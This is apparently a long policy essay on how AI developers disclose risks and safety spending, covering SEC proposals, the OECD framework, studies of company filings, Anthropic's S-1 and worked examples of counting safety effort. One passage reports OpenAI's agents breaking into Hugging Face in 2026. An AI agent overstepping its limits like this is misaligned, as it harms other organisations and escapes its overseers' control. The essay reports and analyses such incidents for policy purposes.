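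OECD staff confirm only that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They don't assess whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from the list for inaccurate answers or for failing to report every year. That is a mild penalty for a company that joined voluntarily, and the OECD would probably learn of an inaccuracy only if someone else exposed it.

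### An AI incident item for the SEC

By October 2025, O'Reilly and Strauss were proposing to use a regulator, the SEC, that could punish false statements. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), their policy brief for the Social Science Research Council, models its proposal on the SEC's cybersecurity rules. Public companies would report to investors in two new places.

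The first is an AI incident item on Form 8-K, alongside the existing item for cyberattacks. A company would report when the use of AI had a material effect on its operations, customers, compliance or finances. The researchers' examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. A company would not have to report a change to a model unless it had a material effect. The researchers had found that companies' existing 8-K reports about AI rarely mentioned risks.

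The second is a yearly section in Form 10-K. Each company would explain where AI fits into its business, who is accountable for it, how staff test and monitor systems, and how they respond when something goes wrong. It would also list important dependencies, such as a single cloud provider. Machine-readable tags would help analysts find the same kind of information across filings.

Strauss and colleagues suggest that the SEC start with guidance on AI, as it did for cybersecurity in 2011, rather than with a new rule. The guidance could list internal signals that should prompt a company to consider filing an 8-K report, such as an unusual rise in harmful outputs or in successful jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A company would have to track these rates to notice a rise, but it wouldn't have to publish them.

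None of this would have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic when the brief came out, because both were private. The researchers blame a 2012 law, the JOBS Act, for letting large companies stay private. Before the act, a company had to start reporting publicly once it had 500 shareholders. The act raised that threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not accredited investors (people or institutions that meet tests of wealth or income). Employees who received shares as pay don't count. A special purpose vehicle, which pools many people's money to buy shares, counts as one shareholder.

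Suppose a private AI company has 300 accredited investors who hold shares directly, another 1,800 who invested through one vehicle, and 2,500 employees with shares. Only 301 shareholders currently count toward the 2,000 that would require it to register, because the vehicle counts as one and the employees are exempt. Strauss and colleagues would count each investor in the vehicle, which would bring the total to 2,100 and require the company to register. They would also narrow the employee exemption and limit how much a company can raise privately, for example to $1 billion over its lifetime. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised more than $50 billion from venture investors in 2025, so the fundraising limit alone might have been enough to require them to register. Congress would have to make at least some of these changes, since the 2,000 threshold is set by statute.

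Registration may be the part of the proposal that would help AI safety most, because it would bring the largest private developers under every SEC rule, including the ones on cyberattacks. The two new AI disclosures look less promising. The researchers write that the cyber rule "seems to have worked" combined with strong enforcement. Companies do report attacks quickly, but as of February 2025 the SEC had not brought a case under the 2023 rule. The yearly AI section would also closely resemble the yearly cyber section, in which companies give similar accounts of committees and frameworks. Even with tagging, a developer could fill several pages without revealing whether it employs ten safety researchers or a thousand.

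Unlike the cyber item, the incident item could cover harm to another company's systems, which the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident generally excludes. OpenAI's agents caused such harm when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Under the proposed item, a listed developer in OpenAI's position would have had to decide whether the break-in had a material effect on its own business. For a company of that size, the cost of the investigation would hardly have been material, but lawsuits or restrictions on its research might have been. If the break-in had failed, the company would probably have had nothing to report, whereas Kolt and colleagues' scheme would cover the attempt.

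The focus on business effects is deliberate. In *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, an article that accompanied the brief, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) contrast two stories about AI risk and argue that "only one belongs in corporate filings". They leave out the story in which a superintelligence escapes human control. This keeps the proposal close to what investors and courts already understand, but it fits awkwardly with the Supreme Court test cited in the brief, which weighs an event's probability against its magnitude. Under that test, a developer that privately believed it had a 2% chance of causing a disaster large enough to bankrupt it would struggle to justify not telling investors.

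### Partnership on AI's draft

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, took up sustainability reporting again in July 2026 with *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft for companies to test. The draft sets out ten disclosures for any company that develops, deploys or uses AI, under four headings that closely follow the ISSB's. It is meant to give existing standards an "AI dimension", so that a company which already has to report material information can work out what to write about AI. It creates no new standard or duty.

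None of the main standards has a topic on AI. The draft is useful because it explains how a company could fit AI into each of them.

| Standard | Test of materiality | Where AI could go |
|---|---|---|
| ISSB's general standard | Financial | A risk or opportunity of its own, or part of another topic |
| SASB | Financial | An added topic, or extra metrics under existing topics |
| European Sustainability Reporting Standards | Financial and impact | A company-specific topic, or part of an existing one |
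| GRI | Impact | A material topic, with disclosures that the company defines |

The audience and the legal authority therefore depend on the standard a company uses. A large European company that judged AI to be a material topic would have to report on it under EU law, and an assurance practitioner would check the report. An American developer might use the same draft for a voluntary report that nobody checks.

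The draft comes closer than the other proposals to covering safety effort. Its risk management considerations include "the resources (people, budget, and time)" that a company allocates to assess, manage and disclose AI-related impacts, risks and opportunities. The Frascati Manual's statistics are also based on people and money, but the draft does not specify a unit of measurement or a boundary for what to count.

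A hypothetical developer shows how much this leaves open. It has 60 full-time safety researchers, 200 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety tests, and 40 lawyers and policy staff who work on AI regulation. It could report any of these figures:

| What the developer counts | People |
|---|---|
| Full-time safety researchers | 60 |
| Researchers and engineers, in full-time equivalents | 80 |
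| Researchers and engineers, by headcount | 260 |
| The same, plus lawyers and policy staff | 300 |

The developer could honestly report any of the four figures, and the largest is five times the smallest. It could report an even higher one, because the wording covers resources for managing opportunities as well as risks, which arguably includes a sales team looking for new uses of a model. The wording doesn't mention compute, although OpenAI's pledge and Anthropic's estimate were both expressed in compute.

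The draft's section on metrics doesn't fill the gap. Partnership on AI considers AI metrics to be at an early stage and many impacts unsuited to numbers, so it lets companies choose the metrics that would help readers make decisions. It does suggest one figure with a clear denominator, the percentage of revenue from high-risk uses, and its examples of these include defence, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Two companies that agreed on which uses are high-risk could produce comparable figures, but these would measure their exposure to risk, not what they do about it.

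Some of this vagueness is reasonable in a document meant for hospitals and retailers as well as AI developers. A retailer that uses a chatbot has little need for a detailed definition of safety research. Partnership on AI also rates SEC filings and European sustainability statements as having limited use for safety researchers, who rely much more on incident reports and the documents that developers publish about individual models.

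### Why there is no AI version of the Frascati Manual here

Witzel and Bhargava, Strauss and colleagues, and Partnership on AI all draw on the ISSB's standards or the SEC's rules. None of the proposals described here is modelled on the Frascati Manual, although its experts have spent sixty years deciding which technical work counts as research. Henrik Skaug Sætra's "AI ESG protocol", published in 2022, seems to be the closest AI equivalent of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. As CIGI describes it, the protocol sorts the effects of a company's AI into three scopes, according to where in the supply chain people experience them. It would help a company organise an account of harms and benefits, but it doesn't measure the work of preventing the harms.

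In ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*, Dan Firger, who advises investors on climate finance and technology, argues that one of the main differences between AI and climate change is that AI has "no equivalent of greenhouse gas emissions" for investors to rally around. That is probably right for AI risk as a whole, but safety effort can be measured in hours of work, dollars or hours of chip time. Developers lack an agreed rule for which work, spending and chip time to count as safety effort.

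### A warning from climate finance

Firger also warns about widening a framework's aims, drawing on a white paper that his firm published in March 2026 after dozens of interviews with people who built climate initiatives, including SASB and the task force behind the ISSB's four headings. He argues that "mission creep" helped cause the political backlash against ESG, as frameworks that had begun with financial materiality drifted into wider social and political questions and lost supporters who had accepted the original purpose. Meanwhile, the number of overlapping initiatives confused investors. He advises anyone working on AI to base the case for disclosure on financial materiality and go through financial regulators.

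This interpretation comes from people who were closely involved, and they may find it easier to blame the movement's wider ambitions than its original plan. Events only partly support it. The appeals court's objection to California's Scope 3 requirement fits the warning well. But the SEC is the kind of regulator Firger recommends, and it presented its climate rule as information for investors, yet the rule still drew lawsuits. Many large companies also use GRI's standards despite its much broader purpose.

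Of the proposals for AI, Partnership on AI's draft is the most open to the criticism, because it covers job quality, human rights and biodiversity as well as accidents and misuse. However, it imposes no duties, so opponents have less to object to. Strauss and colleagues limit disclosure to what matters to investors, as Firger advises, so a dangerous near miss with no effect on the business would stay out of the filing. A standard could also be narrowed by topic, covering only safety staff, spending and compute, regardless of who reads it. That would avoid most of the wider social questions, but its supporters would have to explain to a financial regulator why investors need the figures.

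## What AI companies have told investors, 2022 to 2026

American companies already tell investors a good deal about AI. The share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to Conference Board figures that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Disclosures by these and other companies give some idea of what investors could expect to learn about safety from a new rule.

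### 7,856 reports, mostly about business

Form 8-K has no item for AI, so Strauss and colleagues looked at how companies used the existing items. They used EDGAR, the SEC's public database, to collect the AI-related reports that companies filed between November 1, 2022 and September 18, 2025. After removing duplicates, they sorted the remaining 7,856 reports, from 1,741 companies, by item.

The reports were almost exclusively about commercial matters and rarely mentioned safety. Companies announced that they had licensed a model, rented cloud computing or made a deal over data, or they mentioned AI while reporting their financial results. The researchers also had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, classify the tone of the reports. It rated 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral, so about two-thirds of those it could classify had a positive tone.

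The form's design partly explains this. Companies have an obvious item to use for a major contract or quarterly results, but they put most AI-related impacts under the voluntary Item 8.01, which suggests that they weren't sure where such events belonged. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet filed only 56 of the reports, or 0.7%, so the dataset mostly shows how smaller companies write about AI.

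Shareholders have some reason to distrust companies' good news about AI. They brought seven class actions in 2023 alleging false or misleading statements about AI, 14 in 2024, and 12 in 2025 before Strauss and colleagues published their brief that October. The dataset contains only what companies filed, so researchers need a separate list of failures to count the ones companies didn't disclose.

### What companies had warned of before an incident

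Allmendinger and colleagues built such a list from three public databases of AI incidents, which rely on media coverage. After merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They identified the organisations that had provided or deployed the AI in each case and collected 18,229 filings from the 328 that report to the SEC. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the sorting, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

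Two incidents from November 2024 show how the comparison works. In the first, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's owner, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk and repeated the warning in its next annual report. In the second, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings contained no matching warning before or after the incident.

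For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event.

| | Company had disclosed the type of risk before | Company had not |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it afterwards | 845 | 99 |
| Did not disclose it afterwards | 7 | 950 |

In half of the cases, the company never disclosed the type of risk. Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation and the concentration of power.

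The gap may arise because the companies involved in social harms disclose less about everything. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, and repeated this 1,000 times. If companies had paid no attention to the kind of harm, they would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms. The real figures were 62% and 1%. Differences between companies therefore explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

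The researchers' explanation is that companies disclose harms that somebody can make them pay for. A person who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, but a country whose news has become less reliable usually can't. The researchers observed disclosures, not costs, so they can't rule out that companies failed to report some financially material social harms. Other results support their explanation, though. Of the 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety, failures or limitations of AI systems, 245 matched passages that named only the company as the victim.

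Disclosure has become broader. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed, compared with 26% in the first half of 2026. This could mean that companies understand their risks better, or that they have added more standard warnings, as they did for hacking after the SEC's 2011 guidance. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When an incident matched an existing warning, companies left the passage unchanged or revised it only in general terms 88% of the time. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents.

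The 50% figure also reflects lenient scoring. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, so one vague warning could count as a match for many different accidents. However, an undisclosed incident isn't necessarily a breach of the rules. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents, but a single warehouse injury may well be immaterial for a company of its size.

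The study contains little information about the private developers. About three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that reports to the SEC, and OpenAI was involved in more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

### Risks the largest companies leave out

Companies also write about AI outside their SEC filings, in sustainability reports, ethical principles and web pages, where they don't have to limit themselves to investors' concerns. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked through 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value in December 2025 and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They used the same 24 types of risk and counted any public statement that recognised a risk as existing or relevant, even if the company described no response.

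Of the 100 largest companies, 32% did not acknowledge any AI risk. The researchers estimated that 62% of the top 1,000 did not, plus or minus about eight percentage points. For this estimate, they counted each randomly chosen company nine times because it represented nine companies of similar rank.

The table gives the share of companies that acknowledged some of the risks.

| Risk | 100 largest | 1,000 largest (estimate) |
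|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misaligned AI, which acts against people's goals or values | 2% | 0.2% |
| Racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0% |

The researchers compared these results with 272 experts' ratings of how much harm each risk might do by 2030. The experts put dangerous capabilities, racing and the concentration of power among the five most severe. Overall, their ratings had no clear relationship to what companies acknowledged. The ratings are forecasts, and some may prove wrong, but companies don't seem to have followed any similar ranking of their own.

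Some of these omissions are harmless, since a mining company that uses AI to schedule its lorries has little reason to write about misaligned AI. Developers of general-purpose models have much more reason to, yet of the 13 in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. This group is small and leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private when the researchers drew their sample and have published a lot on misalignment, but it does include Alphabet and Meta.

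Investor rules can't be the only reason for the gaps, since companies were free to use their websites to discuss the concentration of power. Companies probably also avoid subjects that make them look bad or that nobody has asked them about.

Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to link a measure to a particular risk. If a company reports that it has trained 5,000 employees in responsible AI, for example, an outsider can't tell whether the training covered discrimination, fraud or dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies name the risks they face and the measures that address each one.

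### Anthropic's registration statement

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the registration statement a company must file before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. The filing was Anthropic's first formal step out of the group of private developers that these studies miss. It contains the prospectus for investors and is about 240,000 words long, of which about 69,800 are about risk.

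Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company on its first pages as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. The founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so investors who dislike what they read in the risk section will be able to sell their shares but not outvote the founders.

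The risk section covers catastrophic accidents, AI agents that escape control, job losses and the concentration of power in the industry. Several of these are subjects that almost none of the companies in Saeri and colleagues' sample had mentioned. A week later Anthropic amended the filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) highlights a new passage on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on which safeguards it needs as its models improve. In it, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The legal duty to keep a prospectus accurate probably helped to get this important safety information published so promptly.

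The number of words is a poor measure of candour, though. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long section can reflect careful lawyers as much as frank managers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI developers, criticised the filing for mentioning existential risk only briefly and for presenting the problem of aligning AI with human goals mostly as an ordinary technical matter. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

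### Research costs without a safety figure

It is unclear whether the filing gives a separate figure for safety spending. Mowshowitz does not list one among his ten main findings, but he skipped much of the material he considered routine, so the omission is only weak evidence that the filing lacks one. He concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development costs but not to divide them by purpose, so Anthropic could comply without revealing how much of that money went to safety research.

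The cost figures that drew most attention show how Anthropic buys compute, but not how it uses it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and to $2 billion in charges for a donation-matching programme. Rijo reported that it also had about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic could use a chip it rents for ten years to answer customers' questions, train new models or test safeguards.

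The accounts would be more useful if readers could combine them with Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research compute in one week of July. Revenue and the loss imply operating costs of about $17.5 billion for the quarter. Assuming the 6% held for all three months, safety compute would have cost about $105 million if research compute made up a tenth of operating costs, and about $350 million if it made up a third. Neither figure includes safety researchers' salaries. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by publishing its quarterly spending on research compute with the safety share.

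### Chakravorti's second document

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, accepts that the prospectus does its traditional job "with unusual zeal". But it presents harms such as job losses as possible costs to Anthropic, and he objects that nobody has added up the harm the company's products could do to everyone else.

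He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled in a research collaboration with Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity. The cases missing from the prospectus include people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, Polish doctors whose skills declined because they relied on AI, and Kenyan workers who had to label traumatic material. None of these seems to have involved an Anthropic product, so it's not surprising that Anthropic left them out. Stronger examples are overreliance on AI, which the prospectus mentions only once, in passing, and the loss of skills that can follow, which it never mentions. Both could easily result from using Claude.

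Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, which he calls a Public Risk Statement. It would cover harms to people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and explain which measures have worked against those harms. Where people are supposed to supervise an AI system, for example, Anthropic would have to report who checks it and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Readers would learn more about the quality of oversight from this report on practices than from a count of supervisors, but they would find it hard to compare companies unless somebody defined what counts as enough time or authority.

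### The public benefit report

Anthropic already publishes something similar. As a public benefit corporation, it must report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress under five headings, beginning with "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", and ends with comments from the trust. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, promises "concrete proof of our progress". Anthropic plans to publish the report every year.

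Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort and not results. That is somewhat too harsh on the examples in the foreword. With Claude's help, the World Health Organization's Africa office produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day. The time saved is a result, even if it doesn't show that fewer people fell ill. The more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security specialists found with Claude are closer to effort, since the benefit depends on how many are fixed.

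Safety results are much harder to show. If a year passes without anyone using Claude to make a biological weapon, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody capable may have tried. A developer can therefore reasonably report its effort too. But a description of projects without figures for staff, money or compute can't show whether the company is doing more than it did last year.

According to experts cited in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law gives Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected the real test to come when public benefit conflicts with profit.

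### What a prospectus is for

A prospectus exists to help people decide whether to buy shares, which is the obvious reply to Chakravorti. Allmendinger and colleagues would like companies to report on impact materiality as well, but they concede that SEC filings serve investors and that there is no reason for them to include harms that pose no financial risk to the company. Including such harms would also require securities lawyers and regulators to judge matters they know little about, such as the loss of medical skills.

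Chakravorti has largely accepted this by asking for a separate document. He is less consistent when he argues that the harms will eventually matter to investors too, for instance because the cost of checking AI's work could reduce the productivity gains customers are paying for. Financially material harms already belong in the prospectus, so the case for a second document has to rest on the interests of people who aren't investors.

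Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could also get these harms into filings by making companies pay for them. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $3.5 billion, and investors would want to know about a serious chance of that. But they would still learn only the likely cost to the company, which could be far smaller than the harm.

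A voluntary Public Risk Statement would avoid that problem, but Anthropic has an incentive not to write one. It warns investors in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A detailed account of harms to other people would give those people's lawyers considerably more material to use against the company.

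## Classifying AI safety work under each set of rules

A hypothetical AI developer shows how differently the four sets of rules would treat the same work. It spends $1 billion a year building its models and keeping them safe.

| Activity | $ million |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 60 |
| Preference training | 200 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 40 |
| Running misuse filters | 100 |
| Other model research | 600 |
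| Total | 1,000 |

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes this developer's models more useful and less harmful. The dangerous-capability tests check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The misuse filters block harmful requests from customers.

With no rules to follow, the developer would probably count everything with a safety use. That includes every line except other model research, so the developer could truthfully announce that it spends $400 million of its $1,000 million, or 40%, on safety.

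### From 40% to 7% under the Frascati Manual

The Frascati Manual has no category for AI safety, so a statistician using it would have to decide whether the work in each budget line is R&D and whether its main purpose is safety.

Running the filters does not count as R&D because it is routine and is not meant to produce new knowledge or resolve scientific uncertainty. Their $100 million therefore comes out of both the safety spending and the total, which falls to $900 million. If users found a way around the filters and the developer had to invent a new method to stop them, the OECD would count that work as R&D.

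Excluding running costs can leave out a large part of a developer's safety work. OpenAI's monitoring, which has an overhead of about 20%, might still count. The OECD includes a share of overheads such as security and computer services in the cost of the research they support. A statistician could therefore treat the monitoring as part of the cost of the training runs and evaluations it covers, but would exclude very similar software that monitors customers.

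Preference training meets the R&D test, at least when the developer is trying out new methods, but its purpose is harder to determine. The developer spends $300 million of $900 million (33.3%) on safety research if preference training is mainly for safety, but only $100 million (11.1%) if it is mainly to improve the product.

The OECD classifies government research budgets by the purpose the funder gives, partly because the people who carry out the research are the least likely to supply one. At an AI developer, the funder and the researchers usually belong to the same company, so a statistician cannot compare two separate accounts of the purpose.

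The dangerous-capability tests may or may not count as R&D. For public laboratories that mainly check products against standards, the OECD excludes standard testing and benchmarking from R&D but counts the time staff spend devising new or substantially better test methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating advanced models as "nascent", and lists more reliable ways to draw out harmful capabilities as a subject for further research. That is a good argument for counting much of today's testing as R&D, although a developer that runs the same set of questions on every new model is no longer doing much research.

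If all the tests are routine, their $40 million also comes out of the total. If preference training counts as product work, only interpretability remains as safety work, and the developer's share is $60 million of $860 million, or 7.0%.

| What the developer counts | Total ($m) | Safety ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything with a safety use | 1,000 | 400 | 40.0% |
| R&D only, preference training as safety | 900 | 300 | 33.3% |
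| R&D only, preference training as product work | 900 | 100 | 11.1% |
| R&D only, preference training as product work, tests as routine | 860 | 60 | 7.0% |

Most of this range comes from preference training. If the tests are routine but preference training counts as safety, the share is still 30.2%. A standard-setter with little time would do best to spend it on that one line. (The 7.0% looks a lot like Anthropic's estimate of 6% for July 2026, but this is a coincidence. The developer is invented, and Anthropic measured compute, not money.)

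If the developer's testers experimented for a few years and then settled on a reliable procedure, the developer's reported share would fall from 11.1% to 7.0%, even though they would be testing as often as before, at the same cost, and probably better. The Frascati boundary is designed to identify work that seeks new knowledge, but a good deal of safety work consists of applying existing knowledge carefully. A standard for safety effort would therefore need a separate line for operations that includes the filters and the routine tests.

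### Twenty million dollars for an outside evaluator

Suppose the developer also pays $20 million to an outside evaluator. Under its own broad method, it would add the payment to both its safety figure and the total, and report $420 million out of $1,020 million, or 41.2%.

Under the Frascati Manual, how the $20 million is reported depends on what the evaluator does for the money. If the evaluator carries out its own research project, it reports the $20 million as R&D. The developer lists the payment separately, as funding for research done elsewhere, and its in-house figures don't change. The OECD relies on whoever performed the research because they know best what the money bought and in which year they did the work.

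If the evaluator instead sends researchers to work inside the developer on one of the developer's own projects, the developer counts the cost under a heading for external R&D personnel, and its share rises from 11.1% to 13.0% (120 out of 920). If the evaluator only runs standard tests on a finished model, neither has any R&D to report. Someone would have to read the contract to know which treatment applies.

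Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's scopes, both the developer and the evaluator could report the $20 million. The Protocol covers emissions, so this borrows only its structure. A company would report its own work in Scope 1 and its suppliers' work in Scope 3. (Scope 2 covers purchased energy and has no obvious equivalent here.) The developer would report $400 million in Scope 1 and $20 million in Scope 3, and the evaluator would report the same $20 million in its own Scope 1.

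A bank that buys a tenth of the developer's services could in turn report a tenth of the developer's $420 million in its own Scope 3, just as it would report a share of a supplier's emissions.

| | Scope 1 ($m) | Scope 3 ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| Evaluator | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Bank | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Sum | 420 | 62 | 482 |

The three companies would report a combined $482 million of safety effort, although people did only $420 million of work. Counting only Scope 1 gives the correct total. This kind of double counting is tolerable for emissions because it makes more companies responsible for the same tonne. With safety effort, it would give several companies credit for the same work, including $42 million to the bank for buying a chatbot.

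Still, a count limited to developers would miss what their customers spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an industry in which the companies that buy access to a model also pay to make it safer. A travel agency, for instance, might train a customer-service chatbot on its own data so that the chatbot doesn't give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. That spending would be in the agency's own Scope 1. A regulator who wanted the industry total would have to survey thousands of such firms, or accept a figure for developers only.

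### Investor rules and incident rules

The hypothetical developer could follow the rules written for investors without publishing any of these numbers, because neither American accounting rules nor SASB's software standard requires a figure for safety.

That leaves the general duty to report whatever is financially material. Suppose the developer has revenue of $10 billion and closes its interpretability team. It saves $60 million, or 0.6% of revenue, which few investors would notice. If its managers believed that the closure made a ruinous accident more likely, they might well have to disclose that risk. But they could do so in a paragraph about the difficulty of understanding advanced models, without mentioning the $60 million.

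A safety spending figure could become material if the developer had already published one. If it had told investors that 40% of its spending went on safety and then cut this to 10%, the old statement might mislead them. The rules for investors would therefore put more pressure to disclose on a company that had volunteered a figure than on one that had not. Impact materiality would give the developer a stronger reason to report the closure, but would not settle whether preference training belongs in the figure.

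Rules on incidents never require a figure for effort. For example, criminals might get past a developer's misuse filters and use its model to attack a hospital. Under an AI incident item like the one Strauss and colleagues proposed for the SEC, the developer would have to report the attack if it had a material effect on the developer's business. The report would describe what happened and what it cost the company, but it could be identical whether the developer had spent $100 million on filters or nothing. In a year without a material incident, the developer would file no incident report, whatever it had spent.

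Rules on incidents exist to reveal failures, so this isn't a defect in them, but it makes the choice of precedent very important. Of the four precedents, only the Frascati Manual and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol were designed to produce a number, and there are at least four reasons to doubt that their methods will work for AI safety.

### Emissions are physical, and safety effort depends on purpose

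A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from heating a hospital or a yacht, so engineers can measure emissions without knowing what the fuel was for. Two competent engineers who measure the same emissions separately should get almost the same answer, and if they don't, at least one of them has made a mistake.

Reported safety effort, by contrast, can depend on a developer's purpose. Two developers could run the same preference training on the same data with the same chips. If one's main aim was to stop its model from helping criminals and the other's was to win customers, they could report safety effort of 33.3% and 11.1% respectively. Measuring the chips would not reveal an error, because both figures would be correct.

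This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. The Frascati Manual also relies on purpose, and statistical offices have used it for sixty years. Some work has been badly classified, but governments still find the figures useful. Carbon accounting also depends on more than physical measurement. A company's reported emissions depend on which definition of control it chooses, and its market-based figure for electricity depends on contracts that don't change what the power station emits.

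The OECD's convention for clinical trials avoids the need to judge each drug company's motives. A standard for AI could similarly rule that preference training never counts as safety research. This would be unfair to a developer whose preference training really was mostly for safety, but readers would know what the figure excluded and could follow it over time. If the invented developer's share rose from 11.1% to 15% under a fixed convention, the rise would reflect a change in spending, because the developer could not have reclassified its preference training.

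A convention only works if people can apply it without guessing at anyone's intentions, so it has to use features that leave a record. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would give the chip-hours used and details such as the type of work, who ran it, and the model and data involved. A reviewer could then see, for instance, that a training run used examples of refused requests, which is better evidence than a manager's recollection of why the run took place.

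Some ways of dividing compute depend less on motives. Anthropic estimated that research and development led by AI took about 12% of its research compute in the same July week for which it gave the 6% safety figure, EconoTimes reported. Classifying a project as led by AI still requires a definition, but that definition concerns who did the work. The two categories presumably overlap, since an AI agent can do safety research, so adding the two figures would probably count some compute twice.

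Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method, logging, would not be robust enough by itself to verify an AI slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to deceive them. This estimate is for a proposed system and may be optimistic. If it is roughly right, the uncertainty from dishonest records would be much smaller than the gap between 11.1% and 33.3% that honest people can produce by disagreeing about one line.

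### Companies want this figure to be high

Companies that misreport will usually want to understate their emissions but overstate their safety effort. Unlike carbon accounting rules, rules for safety disclosure therefore have to guard mainly against overstatement.

The rules and checks in carbon accounting are mostly meant to catch omissions. If a standard-setter copied them for AI safety, a developer that wanted a high figure could include every filter, every test and all its preference training, and report 40% while following the rules. A checker would have to look for work that doesn't belong in the figure, and the safer rule would be to leave out whatever is in doubt.

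The Frascati Manual is the better model here because companies can also gain from exaggerating R&D, as the Chinese firms did when they relabelled overheads. Exaggerating would be even easier for the developer, which could triple its share from 11.1% to 33.3% by reclassifying work its researchers actually do.

Developers don't always have an incentive to report a high figure, however. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's filing for investors plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other developers don't, but wants the other measures for slowing AI development to apply across the industry. That makes sense for a company selling shares, because buyers may worry that its commitment to safety will let rivals get ahead. A developer might therefore want a high figure for regulators and recruits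 and a low one for shareholders. Without a common definition, the invented company could put 40% in its safety report and 7.0% in its prospectus, and defend both figures.

Conflicting incentives could even be useful if the developer had to give everyone the same figure, because exaggerating its safety spending would please regulators but might alarm investors. I would not be surprised if looking safe still mattered more to developers most of the time, since safety research costs little compared with the chips they buy, but concern about investors should reduce the exaggeration somewhat.

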